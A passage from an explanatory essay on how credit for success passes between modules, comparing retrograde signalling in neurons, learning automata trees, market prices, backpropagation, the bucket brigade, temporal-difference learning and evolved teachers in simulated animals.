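Some recent results fit less well with learning from use. In fruit flies, cutting one branch of an axon triggers a weaker injury response if another branch still has its synapses. *Axonal injury signaling is restrained by a spared synaptic branch* (2025) found no sign that the surviving branch had to transmit anything for this. The neuron seems to respond to still having a target, regardless of how much the target uses its signals.

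The step from a neuron back to the neuron before it is the least certain. Fly larvae compensate for weak signals to their muscles by changing how neurons further back fire. *Behavioral resilience via dynamic circuit firing homeostasis* (2025) proposes that a signal may pass from the muscle to the motor neuron and then to the neuron before it, but ordinary sensory feedback could explain the compensation just as well. Compensation also works against selection, because the neurons make up for a weak output, whereas Harris's rule would let their latest changes fade. The review *Synaptic control of retinal ganglion cell survival and axon regeneration* (2026) reports that, in the mammalian eye, the messenger that passes from an injured cell back to its input neurons is still largely uncharacterised.

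In development, a neuron's targets help determine whether it survives, and changes at its outputs can reshape its inputs. It is still a conjecture that adults learn this way. None of these experiments followed an adult animal as it learned a task and checked whether the lasting input changes were the ones that had strengthened the outputs.

### Reading success from a change in share

In *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, Armstrong (2026) proves that in a much simpler system, how often a module is used can carry all the information it needs. Consider a platform that sends each user's request to one of several providers of language models. The provider passes the request to one of its models, and the model passes it to one of several computer set-ups. The platform judges the answer and adjusts how often it picks each provider, but it never shares its verdict.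 The question is whether the providers and models can still learn.

Each chooser in this tree is a learning automaton, a unit that keeps a probability for each of its options and adjusts these probabilities after success or failure. Researchers have studied trees of such units since 1981, but they assumed that every unit on the active path received the result. In Armstrong's version, only the root, here the platform, receives the result. Credit therefore runs from the root towards the leaves, in the same direction as the requests. In the robot, credit runs from C to A, opposite to the signals. But in both cases, the supplier of a service learns from the module that uses it.

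The proof requires a condition on how the units learn. Let w_i be the probability of the option that a unit has just picked, and w_i′ its probability after the update. The rule must satisfy

$$w_i' > w_i \ \text{ after success}, \qquad w_i' \le w_i \ \text{ after failure}$$

Armstrong calls such rules sign-separating. Several standard rules qualify. After success, they move the chosen option's probability a fraction η of the way to 1. After failure, the reward-inaction rule changes nothing, and the reward-penalty rule cuts the chosen option's probability by the fraction η. Rules that shift probability towards whichever option has the best record so far don't qualify, because that option may not be the one just chosen.

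After each request, every provider or model on the path receives one bit indicating whether the unit above it raised its share. Each treats a rise as success and anything else as failure, then updates its own options. Armstrong works through two rounds with η = 0.1. The platform picks provider 1 both times, and provider 1 picks first model a, which succeeds, and then model b, which fails.

| | Start | After success | After failure |
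|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's share for provider 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Platform's share for provider 2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.505 |
| Provider 1's share for model a | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.595 |
| Provider 1's share for model b | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.405 |

Provider 1's share rises by 0.050, so it credits model a. Its share then falls by 0.055, so it penalises model b. Provider 2's share moves the opposite way each time, although provider 2 did nothing. If it learned from those changes, it would draw the opposite conclusion from each result, so the protocol lets only the units on the active path update.

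The proof is by induction from the top of the tree down. The root receives the result, so it updates correctly. Suppose a unit on the path has updated with the correct result. If the result was a success, the condition guarantees that the share of the option the unit picked went up, so that option registers a success. If it was a failure, the share did not go up, so the option registers a failure. Either way, the next unit also updates correctly, and so on down to the last chooser. The only other requirement is that no probability has reached exactly 0 or 1.

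With the same random choices, the tree therefore behaves exactly as if the root had broadcast the result to every unit on the path. Earlier convergence results for broadcast trees carry over, provided their rules meet the condition, but the weaknesses of broadcasting carry over too. If a good provider happens to pick a poor model, both lose share. The size of the change doesn't help identify which was at fault, because it depends only on the old shares and the same success or failure.

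The root can also use any criterion to judge results. The units below treat an increase in a provider's share as a success, whatever caused it. If the platform favoured a provider because it was cheap, the whole branch would learn as if the provider's answers had been good.

Armstrong checked the theorem on simulated trees with up to 16,384 leaves, using 300-digit arithmetic. All 4,150,000 decoded bits were correct. An earlier version with ordinary computer arithmetic misread 33,932 bits, or 0.8%, because some probabilities came so close to 0 or 1 that rounding erased the change or pushed them out of range. With a more careful update, ordinary arithmetic made no errors in 3.4 billion comparisons on trees built from census data, school test results and a stock index. Since the theorem was already proved, these runs mainly show when software can reproduce its result.

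Another experiment moved the best leaf to a different part of a 27-leaf tree several times. Under reward-inaction, the units came to choose the old path almost every time and kept choosing it after each move. With a minimum share of 1% for every option, the same rule succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.0% with a broadcast. The small loss came from how the program enforced the minimum. It reset any share that passed a limit and rescaled the rest, which sometimes erased a rise after a success or raised a share after a failure.

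One faulty unit can spoil the learning below it. Suppose a provider has two models that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, and it uses Armstrong's proposed rule for spreading requests over the better options. If the provider reads the success-or-failure bit correctly, its success rate settles at about 83%. If it reads every result as a success, its success rate averages 70%, no better than choosing at random. If it reads every bit backwards, it sends more requests to the worse model and its success rate falls to about 64%.

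For this new rule, Armstrong proves that the average behaviour of a single unit converges when its options have fixed success rates. In a real tree, those rates keep changing because the levels below are also learning. No one has yet proved whether a whole tree of such units converges when they all learn at once.

The theorem also requires a provider to know the exact sign of each change in its share, which it cannot learn by counting its requests. It would need to count about 400 requests to estimate a share near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.025, but the share may change after every request. The platform must therefore publish the shares or send the provider the sign. A platform that can do this could often send the result just as easily, so the protocol is most useful where shares are already visible and results are not.

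Most importantly, the theorem requires each unit to pick only one option at a time. But a neuron typically receives many inputs at once, and a team of language models may combine several drafts into one answer. When several suppliers contribute to the same result, one success or failure doesn't show which of them helped, and the theorem does not apply.

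## How do payments between modules differ from backpropagation?

Backpropagation can distinguish between suppliers that contribute to the same result, because it sends each of them its own derivative.

### Messages between neighbours

Suppose each module in the robot multiplies its input by an adjustable number, its weight. The camera sends A an input of 1. The weights of A, B and C are 2, 2.5 and 2, so A outputs 2, B outputs 5 and C outputs 10. The robot's reward equals C's output.

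Backpropagation starts at the end. One more unit from C would add 1 to the reward. One more unit from B would add 2 to C's output, so C sends B the message 2. One more unit from A would add 2.5 to B's output, and each of those units is worth 2, so B sends A the message 5. Every module follows the same rule, which is the chain rule from calculus:

$$\text{value of one more unit of input} = \text{value of one more unit of output} \times \frac{d\,\text{output}}{d\,\text{input}}$$

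A module that supplies its output to several others adds up their messages. Each module multiplies the value of its output by its input to calculate how its weight affects the reward.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Weight | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Output | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Value of one more unit of output | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of the weight on the reward | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If each module raises its weight by a hundredth of its entry in the last row, the weights become 2.05, 2.54 and 2.05, and the reward rises from 10 to about 10.67. Each module needed only its own input and weight and a message from its neighbour. *Grammars for Games* accordingly describes backpropagation as a computation of the gradient (the full list of derivatives) distributed over a network.

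### Prices in a supply chain

Prices in a market can follow the same rule. *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* imagines one firm that turns natural gas into ethylene, a second that turns ethylene into plastic and a third that moulds the plastic into food boxes. Suppose the third firm can make y(b) boxes from b units of plastic. Its profit is

$$p_{\text{box}}\, y(b) - p_{\text{plastic}}\, b$$

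If the firm is too small to affect prices, it buys plastic until one more unit no longer adds to its profit. At that point the derivative of the profit is zero, so

$$p_{\text{plastic}} = p_{\text{box}} \times y'(b)$$

This works the same way as C's message to B. The plastic maker's profit calculation then sets the price of ethylene, and each earlier price is set the same way, back to the gas. If a box costs 1, the price of each material is the derivative of the number of boxes with respect to the amount of that material. The match with backpropagation holds only at equilibrium. The essay describes a market out of equilibrium as an unusual variant of gradient descent, in which firms use local information to move in a generally useful direction.

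*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) extends the result to markets with many goods. A firm that can predict the prices of its products can use the chain rule to calculate what to offer for each input, without estimating what anything else in the economy is worth.

The recursion also works on a graph, where firms are points and goods flow along arrows between them. Let firm j turn an input z_j into an output f_j(z_j), and let s_ij be the share of firm i's output that goes to buyer j. The shadow price p_i of firm i's output is the amount by which one more unit would raise the consumers' total utility, a number for how well off they are. It follows from two equations:

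$$q_j = f_j'(z_j)\, p_j, \qquad p_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\, q_j$$

Here q_j is the value of one more unit arriving at buyer j. For a consumer, it is the extra utility. If B sends three quarters of its output to C, where a unit is worth 2, and one quarter to another buyer, where a unit is worth 6, B's output has a shadow price of 3. Total utility would rise if B shifted some output to the second buyer. At equilibrium, one more unit is worth the same to every buyer that B still supplies.

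In a chain, each firm has one buyer and every share is 1, so the two equations reduce to backpropagation. Each firm corresponds to a layer of a neural network, and each good it makes corresponds to one unit in that layer. If B raises its weight by a small amount, its output rises by twice that amount because its input is 2. B sells at the posted price of 2, so its profit rises by 4 per unit of weight, the same number as in the table. A firm that adjusts its weights in small steps to increase its profit at the posted prices therefore makes the same changes as a layer under backpropagation. The converse holds for networks whose units never output negative numbers, since a firm can't ship a negative quantity of plastic.

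The same equations can also describe decisions over time. Suppose the firms no longer transform anything, and a single item moves through the graph, earning a reward r_ij whenever it goes from i to j. The shares become probabilities, and the price at i becomes

$$p_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\,(r_{ij} + p_j)$$

Much of reinforcement learning is based on the Bellman equation. In it, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

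These results need smooth production functions, because otherwise the derivatives may not exist. They also assume that the graph has no loops, since in a loop a price can feed back into itself and grow. Finally, they take the consumers' utility as given, so prices explain how a consumer's wants become a reward for the gas company, but not where those wants come from. Explaining the wants by evolution raises the same question about evolution.

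The equations also don't show how firms arrive at the right prices. One proposal is that shares grow in proportion to the revenue they bring, the way successful variants spread in a population. But this assumes the rule instead of deriving it from the behavior of firms with limited budgets. Real people and firms mostly set rewards by rules of thumb, so the recursion is better understood as an ideal. Even treating it as an ideal would require an argument that anyone who departs from it ends up worse off.

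### The bucket brigade as prediction

Temporal-difference learning estimates the values in the Bellman equation from experience. A chess player who loses a queen for nothing doesn't need to wait for checkmate to lower their estimate of winning. Similarly, the method keeps a value V for each state and moves it a fraction α of the way towards the value of the state that followed. When no reward arrives in between, the update is

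$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

In the bucket brigade, a rule in the middle of a chain loses its own bid and gains the next one. Collecting the terms gives

$$S_i \leftarrow S_i + c\,(S_{i+1} - S_i)$$

The two updates are identical, with c in place of α. Sutton pointed this out in a 1988 paper on temporal-difference methods, and suggested viewing each rule's strength as a prediction of the eventual payoff. Both methods judge each step by the next one instead of by the final outcome, an idea borrowed from Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

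In the robot, temporal-difference learning with a step size of 0.1 and a final result of 100 would produce the same strengths as the bucket brigade on every trial. Subtracting C's bid does the same arithmetic as correcting a prediction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a market in which agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, keeps any reward its action brings and collects the next winner's bid. At equilibrium, each agent has an incentive to bid the value of the current state.

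The two methods give different results when several modules supply the same buyer. If two rules both post the message that C matches, each receives half of C's bid, so their strengths settle at 50 instead of 100. With a third supplier, they would settle at about 33, even if the third contributed nothing. A prediction does not need to be split, so each rule's prediction of how the trial will end should be 100.

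Sutton thought the most important difference between the bucket brigade and temporal-difference learning was what receives credit. The bucket brigade credits the rules whose messages activated the next rule, whereas temporal-difference learning credits whatever came just before. The bucket brigade therefore uses one mechanism to assign credit both across time and among the parts of the system. The alternative is to use temporal-difference learning across time and backpropagation among the parts. Charles Anderson had already done this in programs that balanced a broomstick and solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Sutton left open which approach was better. Combining temporal-difference learning with backpropagation has since had the more impressive results, beginning in the 1990s with Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which eventually played better than the best human players.

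Treating strength as a prediction also has practical limits. *Tournament selection in zeroth-level classifier systems based on average reward reinforcement learning* (2016) replaced the bucket brigade in Wilson's simplified system ZCS with R-learning, a related method that maximises average reward per step, to support longer chains of actions. R-learning made some strengths negative. A prediction can sensibly be negative, but ZCS picks rules with a probability proportional to their strength, and a probability can't be negative, so the researchers also had to change how the system selected rules.

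### An amount and a direction

B can't learn from a payment whether a higher reading would have been worth more, so it has to try one. A derivative of 2 gives B that information without a trial. Derivatives are a big advantage in a network with millions of weights, because they let every weight move in a useful direction after each example.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recast a neural network as a market. Each trader stands for a layer with fixed weights, and the winning traders together perform the same computation as the network. Training consists of payments that shift wealth to better traders, including new ones with different weights. Unlike backpropagation, these payments don't indicate how to adjust any trader's weights. The researchers expect the market to be more flexible, since it could use more steps on harder problems. This is still a proposal, and it is unclear how standard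 reinforcement-learning problems would fit the version of the market with many goods.

Payments have an advantage over backpropagation when derivatives are unavailable. As Sutton notes, backpropagation requires units whose outputs are deterministic and differentiable. If B can report only "ripe" or "unripe", C can't calculate the effect of a slightly riper report, because B can't make one. Derivatives may also be unavailable because B is a program that another company runs on its own servers and whose inner workings are hidden. In either case, C can still pay B for a useful answer.

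A derivative also doesn't measure whether a module is worth keeping. Suppose the robot does best when B sends exactly 0.6 and slightly worse with any other value. At 0.6 the derivative is zero, so backpropagation doesn't change B, even though the robot would pick no apples without it. A payment of 6 on every trial reflects that dependence and could keep B from being removed, whereas selecting only modules with large derivatives would remove B once its output was optimal.

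Gradients don't divide up the reward either. In the linear example, one more unit of output from A, B and C is worth 5, 2 and 1 respectively. These values add up to 8, but the total has no particular meaning because each value is a rate. Multiplying each rate by the quantity gives a sum of money. A's 2 units at 5, B's 5 units at 2 and C's 10 units at 1 are each worth 10. If the modules traded at these prices, C would receive 10 and pay B 10, B would pay A 10, and A would pay 10 for the camera image. This is the bucket brigade's steady state, in which each rule pays out as much as it receives.

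That balance depends on the modules being linear. If C's output grew only with the square root of B's signal, one more unit from B would be worth half as much, so C would pay B 5 and keep 5 as profit. With two suppliers, the bills can exceed the reward. Suppose B multiplies the signals from two detectors, 2 and 5, and the robot earns the product, 10. One more unit from the first detector would add 5, and one more from the second would add 2. At those prices, B owes the first detector 2 × 5 = 10 and the second 5 × 2 = 10, a total of 20.

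This problem doesn't arise in backpropagation, which uses the derivatives 5 and 2 only to adjust weights. C gives up nothing when it sends a derivative, so it can send one to every supplier. A payment scheme has only 10 to share between the two detectors, so it needs another rule for dividing it.

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski calls backpropagation essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. This is a fair description when every module is differentiable and the goal is to improve them all, but less so when the system has to choose which modules to run or keep, as Holland's did.

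### Where the first derivative comes from

In the linear example, we knew that one more unit from C adds 1 to the reward. A real robot doesn't have this information. An apple in the basket doesn't show how many apples a slightly firmer grip would have brought. The chain rule can carry a derivative from C back to A, but the derivative of the reward with respect to C's output has to come from another source.

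Demski contrasts learning to act with learning to predict, where only the predictor gets information about which way to correct itself. He concludes that updates for actions have to come from a source that already has updates. The system therefore first learns to predict how much reward will follow, then uses those predictions to judge its actions.

In actor-critic methods, the critic learns to estimate future reward, and the actor chooses what to do. If the estimate rises after an action, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. These methods are usually called model-free because they don't predict what the world will look like. Demski counts the critic as a model in a looser sense, since it predicts future reward.

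Readers of the essay's first version objected that policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, need no such predictor. These methods credit a reward to every action that came before it. Demski compares this to a company that earns $100,000 in a quarter and gives its chief executive a fraction of the money, without knowing whether the executive deserves it. Some bonuses will reward bad decisions, but over many quarters the mistakes should cancel out and leave the right incentive.

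Demski revised the essay to include this reply and accepted that policy gradients lessen the problem, but still had reservations. The estimates are much noisier, and they seem to require the learner to return to the same kind of situation repeatedly, which might take far too long in a real environment. Demski was unsure which assumptions the theory requires and called the wider argument conjectural.

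The on-off network that Gupta and colleagues trained supports the objection, since it learned, though slowly, from a broadcast reward without a critic. So a model is not strictly necessary for learning to act. The objection is less convincing for a learner that meets each situation only once, since the errors then have little chance to cancel. Evolution also learns without a model, as Demski acknowledges, because reproductive success directly determines which variants spread. But an animal can't use that feedback to improve within its own lifetime.

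Demski's proposed two-part system has its own weakness. The predictor has to stay accurate, so the part that acts must not be able to distort the predictor for its own benefit. The bucket brigade doesn't separate predicting from acting, because a rule's strength is both a prediction and the money it bids with.

### Neurons that pass incentives or derivatives

It is hard to say whether neurons could send useful derivatives backwards, because backpropagation seems to need connections that run in both directions with the same strength. David Balduzzi's *Cortical prediction markets* avoids the problem by passing back incentives instead. Each of a neuron's input weights comes to reflect the expected reward when the neuron and that input fire together. The sum of a neuron's active output weights therefore measures its usefulness to the neurons it supplies, and separate feedback weights from those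 neurons provide an estimate of this sum. When the neuron and an input both fire, the neuron strengthens that input in proportion to the feedback it receives.

Balduzzi tested this on two simple visual tasks. In the first, a network had to anticipate the path of a target moving along the edge of a 20-by-20 grid. Only the motor neurons at the end received rewards and punishments, while two intermediate groups of 100 neurons learned from feedback. When only the motor neurons could learn, 95% of the network's responses were correct, but it made just 243 correct responses per 1,000 time steps. When all the groups learned, accuracy rose to 98% and correct responses to 672. In the second task, the network had to move its centre of vision onto an object. Letting all the groups learn raised accuracy from 93% to 95%, and correct responses from 80 to 207.

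The feedback weights ended up almost identical to the forward weights they were meant to estimate. This supports the idea that neurons can learn how useful they are, at least over one step back from the reward. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this for harder tasks, because the estimate is only as good as the match between a neuron's inputs and what rewards the neurons it supplies. The feedback is an amount that increases when the motor neurons rely on a signal, but it doesn't measure how a small change in that signal would affect the reward.

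A later model passes back derivatives themselves. Fan and Mysore (2024), in *Contribute to balance, wire in accordance*, propose that each neuron holds a quantity of credit as well as a firing rate. Neuron i gives the neuron j that supplies it an amount

$$g_{ji} = c_i\, f(s_i)\, w_{ij}$$

where c_i is neuron i's own credit, w_ij is the strength of the connection from j to i, and s_i is neuron i's total input. The function f is largest when signals that excite the neuron and signals that inhibit it are in balance. Neuron j's credit is the sum of what it receives. Once the credits settle, each connection changes by

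$$\Delta w_{ij} = c_i\, f(s_i)\, x_j$$

where x_j is the firing rate of neuron j.

Fan and Mysore prove that in a layered network these changes are the same as those of backpropagation, under two main conditions. The function f must equal the derivative of the neuron's response to its input, and the output neurons' credit must stay fixed at the derivative that starts the chain. For a common measure of error, that starting credit is the target minus the output. In the linear robot, f is always 1, so a credit of 1 at C becomes 2 at B and 5 at A, and the weight changes are 5, 4 and 5, as in the table.

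The credit travels backwards through the same synapse that carried the signal forwards, so the forward and backward strengths match automatically. Fan and Mysore expect firing to settle within milliseconds and credit within seconds, before the connections change over seconds to minutes. The input and the error signal would have to last throughout this process. That is demanding, particularly since the tadpole experiments pointed to physical transport along the axon, which takes longer over greater distances. The error can also be negative, so the chemical messenger would need a way to represent negative credit.

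The proof shows what such a rule would compute if neurons followed it. In their simulations, Fan and Mysore replace the input and error signals with random noise to study what patterns of connections emerge, and find that the patterns depend on the learning rate. The simulations don't test learning on a task.

Fan and Mysore describe neurons as distributing credit, but a neuron does not lose the credit it distributes. In the robot, credit grows from 1 to 5 on its way back to A. This is correct for a derivative, because two further modules amplify a small change in A's output. If A could spend those 5 units as payment, they would no longer correspond to anything the robot had earned.

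## Why would selection produce a module that rewards others?

In the models described so far, modules pass credit back because a researcher wrote a rule that makes them do so. In a brain, such a rule has to evolve. This looks puzzling, because a circuit that trains another circuit uses energy and gets nothing in return. One answer is an argument from selection:

1. Selection acts on whole organisms, which either reproduce or don't.
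2. Organisms inherit different wiring, and in some of them one part trains another part well.
3. These organisms learn useful behaviour soon enough to leave more offspring than the rest.
4. The wiring therefore spreads, although the part that teaches gains nothing by teaching.

Suppose the builder copies each robot in proportion to the apples it picks, and robots in which B trains A well pick 10% more than the others. The ratio of these robots to the others then grows by 10% per generation, so their share rises from 1% to half in about 48 generations. With a 1% advantage, this would take about 460 generations. These figures don't depend on what B gains by training A.

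The first premise is fairly safe for animals, since the cells of a body share a genome. The other two need more evidence, because random variation may never produce a good teacher, and the benefits of a good teacher may not outweigh its drawbacks.

### Is a lifetime long enough?

A learner performs badly while it is learning, and Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, add that it may learn the wrong thing if it misses a vital experience. Suppose a hard-wired robot picks h apples a day from its first day. A learning robot picks s apples a day for L days, then g apples a day for the rest of its life. Over a lifetime of T days, the learner picks more if

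$$T > L \, \frac{g - s}{g - h}$$

With h = 6, s = 2, g = 8 and L = 10, the learner must live more than 30 days to pick more apples than the hard-wired robot. In 20 days it would pick 100 apples against the hard-wired robot's 120, but in 100 days it would pick 740 against 600. If the hard-wired robot could also pick 8 apples a day, the learner would never catch up.

Learning can still help evolution find the hard-wired solution. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes a model that Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built in 1987 to show this. Each organism has 20 connections that can be on or off, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings is useful. The genes fix some connections and leave others open. The organism then guesses the open ones at random, up to 1,000 times, and the sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it tends to have.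 Evolution found the right setting only when the organisms could learn.

Learning helped because organisms whose genes set only some connections correctly could still succeed. If the genes set ten connections correctly and leave ten open, an organism has a 62% chance of finding the answer in 1,000 guesses. With only 100 guesses, the chance drops to 9%, so a short life removes most of the benefit.

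Over the generations, the genes set more of the connections correctly. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that organisms first have to learn can later become innate. This limits the argument for teaching circuits, because they add nothing once a behaviour is innate. Selection should therefore preserve them mainly where organisms have something new to learn in each lifetime.

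In Hinton and Nowlan's model, however, the experimenters determined when a network had found the solution and should stop guessing, as Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. An animal needs its own way to tell whether a change was good. It could learn one, but then it would need a way to judge that learning, and so on. Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one evaluator has to be innate.

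### Teachers that evolved in simulations

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let the evaluator evolve. Their simulated animals live on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each animal has two small neural networks. The action network chooses the next move. The evaluation network converts what the animal senses into a number E, which represents how good its situation is. Animals inherit the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network, but only the action network changes during life. It learns from the change in the evaluation:

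$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is what the animal senses at time t. If E rises after a move, the action network becomes more likely to make that move again. The experimenters supply no reward. If an evaluation network gives high numbers to being near predators, its owner learns to approach them and probably dies before reproducing.

Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before dying out. Mitchell and Forrest recount that populations that only learned lasted almost as long, while those that only evolved died out much sooner. The genes also showed a version of the Baldwin effect. In early generations, the genes that made nearness to food count as good stayed nearly constant across the population, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied. Later this pattern reversed, apparently because the animals now approached food from birth.

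The original report of the experiment included no statistical tests and omitted many of the settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment and ran 4,000 trials of each version, with a limit of 2,000 steps per trial.

| Version | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
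| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The rebuilt version confirms the original order, but the evolved teacher contributes less than one might expect. Animals that learned without inheriting anything outlasted animals with fixed random weights by 109 steps, even though selection had never shaped their evaluation networks. Evolution added only another 61 steps. Replacing both networks with short lists of if-then rules raised survival more, from 1,075 to 1,277 steps. The 2,000-step limit may have given evolution too little time to produce good teachers.

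Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi tried a different kind of teacher in 1993. Their simulated animals also searched a grid for food, but the inherited teaching part did not rate situations. It received the same inputs as the acting part and produced a target for each output. The weight on input x then changed by

$$\Delta w = \eta \, (t - o) \, x$$

where o is the actual output, t is the target and η is a small step size. In the terms used earlier, this teacher gives instruction instead of reward. Robinson and Bullinaria, in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, recount that these networks did better than networks with fixed inherited weights, but that another group found the opposite on a similar task in the same year.

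It is not obvious why a teacher that sets targets should help, because if it can work out the right output from the same inputs, evolution could connect it directly to the muscles. Ackley and Littman's evaluator avoids this objection because it responds to the results of a move, which the action network can't sense in advance. A teacher that sets targets can be useful only if gradually changing the weights does something that fixed weights can't, such as storing a trace of the animal's experience.

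A later experiment by Nolfi and Parisi fits this explanation. Simulated robots had to find an invisible target in an arena whose walls were either dark or bright. The robots could detect dark walls from about 1 cm away and bright walls from about 6 cm, so each arena needed a different way of exploring, and no robot inherited information about which arena it would face. Because the two arenas activated the sensors differently, the same inherited teacher produced different teaching signals in each. Robots with a teacher performed worse than robots with fixed weights before learning, but better afterwards. Selection had evidently favoured starting weights that were good to learn from over weights that worked well at birth.

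Robinson and Bullinaria tested the explanation more directly. Their simulated animals had to bury food in summer to survive a winter without any. When the animals could sense the season and their own energy level, those with a teacher survived no longer than those with fixed weights. When they could sense only where the nearest food was, animals with fixed weights lasted about 410 days and those with a teacher about 450. The teacher had become a kind of timer that switched the animal from burying food to eating it, but only once. When each connection could evolve its own learning rate, animals switched back and forth over many years and regularly reached the simulation's 5,000-day limit.

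Le (2019), in *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, makes the animals compete. Twenty of them search for 50 pieces of food in a square world 640 units on a side. Each animal has an action module and a reinforcement module, and each module has ten hidden units. The action module learns by backpropagation, using the reinforcement module's outputs as targets. Evolution runs for 100 generations of 5,000 steps, and an animal's fitness is the number of pieces it eats.

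On an easy map, where the animals started facing the food, those that evolved and taught themselves ate on average about 40 more pieces each than those that only evolved. On a harder map, where they started facing the wrong way, animals that only evolved ate nothing. Animals that taught themselves without inheriting anything did worse on both maps than those that evolved and taught themselves.

This result is weaker evidence for good teaching than it looks. Le suggests that the constant changes to the action module may at first have made some animals wander at random until a few found the food by chance. A poor teacher could have caused the same wandering. The experiment also lacks a version in which animals inherit their starting weights but receive a random teacher, so it can't show how much of the later improvement came from better teaching.

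### When judging is easier than doing

Batali and Grundy tested when an evolved evaluator is useful. They built three worlds with 16 states and four actions each, and evolved populations of 60 agents. In the design closest to Ackley and Littman's, an inherited evaluator rated each new state and trained the network that chose the actions. The table gives the average fitness at generation 200 over ten runs for agents that could not learn, short-lived learners and long-lived learners.

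| World | No learning | 100 rounds of life | 500 rounds of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. In count-flip, where the right actions were easy to evolve directly, short-lived learners did slightly worse than agents that could not learn. In small-world, one simple rule determined which states were good and another determined where each action led. But the two rules followed cycles of different lengths, so the best action in each state was hard to encode in the genes. Evolution could more easily produce a module that evaluated states well than one that chose actions well, and the first module could then train the second.

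The same may be true of many animals. A few genes might be enough to make sweetness rewarding, but the movements needed to pick an apple depend on the tree, the branch and the animal's own growing body. Batali and Grundy also criticise Ackley and Littman for making judgment too easy by giving their evaluation network the animal's health and energy as inputs. In Batali and Grundy's worlds, the input didn't mark which features affected fitness, but fairly accurate evaluators still evolved in some cases.

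The evolved evaluators also misrepresented the worlds in systematic ways that often made good behaviour more likely. This is expected, because selection favours an evaluator for what the animal goes on to do. An evaluator that exaggerates the value of a useful halfway point could therefore outcompete an accurate one.

### Learning rules discovered across many lifetimes

Researchers have since searched for whole learning rules in a similar way. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues searched for a rule that determines both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. They trained the rule only in toy worlds, but agents that used it also learned to play Atari games reasonably well. Its successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), DiscoRL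 matched or surpassed human-designed rules on Atari and two other sets of games.

The search trains many agents under the current rule, checks how well they perform and adjusts the rule. The agents need long lifetimes. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller budget, puts the lifetime of each DiscoRL agent at between 20 million and 200 million steps. One version of DiscoRL reached its best rule after about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or about 34 billion steps in total.

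DiscoRL shows that a slow outer process can produce a better teaching signal than the ones people have designed. However, this process uses gradients to calculate how a small change in the learning rule would affect the agents' later performance, whereas evolution only keeps the variants that survive. It is also unclear how such a rule would perform among other learners. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* raises this problem for an agent whose partner is also learning. Each one's changes alter what the other experiences, as is also true of modules in a chain.

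### How a learned area gains the power to reward

In Ackley and Littman's animals, the part that rewards does not learn during life. Selection can therefore explain an innate teacher, but a learned module that rewards others needs a further step. Gerald Edelman, who argued that the brain works by selecting among groups of neurons, suggested a basis for this step in value systems, which are groups of neurons that respond to events important for survival. They release chemicals such as dopamine over wide areas of the brain, which strengthen connections that have just been active. Innate value is the ability of certain events, such as the taste of food, to trigger this release from birth.

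Karl Friston, Edelman and colleagues simulated the further step in *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (1994). They also made the connections leading into the value system adjustable and let the value system's signal strengthen them. Suppose the robot has an innate value system that responds to an apple in the basket. B's "ripe apple" signal usually comes shortly before that response, so the connection from B to the value system grows. Eventually B can trigger the value system's signal by itself, and that signal strengthens whatever A did just beforehand. B has then acquired value and can reward A before any apple arrives.

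The simulated brain first learned to turn its eye towards an object, and it learned this better when the inputs to the value system could change. It then learned to tell sounds apart with no direct reward, because the sounds predicted sights that had already acquired value. This learning withstood slight punishment, so acquired value can work against innate value, at least for a while.

Recordings from monkeys show a similar shift. *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, summarises experiments in which Wolfram Schultz gave monkeys juice after a flash of light. At first their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. After training, they responded to the light instead, and their activity dipped if the juice failed to come. This looks like temporal-difference learning, in which credit moves back to the earliest reliable sign of reward. But Byrnes notes that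 the match isn't exact, because the response to the light grows faster during training than the response to the juice fades, whereas under temporal-difference learning the two should change in step.

### A separate reward for each circuit

A value system that broadcasts one signal to the whole brain would have the noise problem described earlier. Byrnes proposes that many circuits receive their own signals. Some learn from familiar rewards, such as good food, and others from a reward tailored to one subsystem. Still others receive a correction, which might teach a circuit in the amygdala, for example, to fire whenever it is time to flinch.

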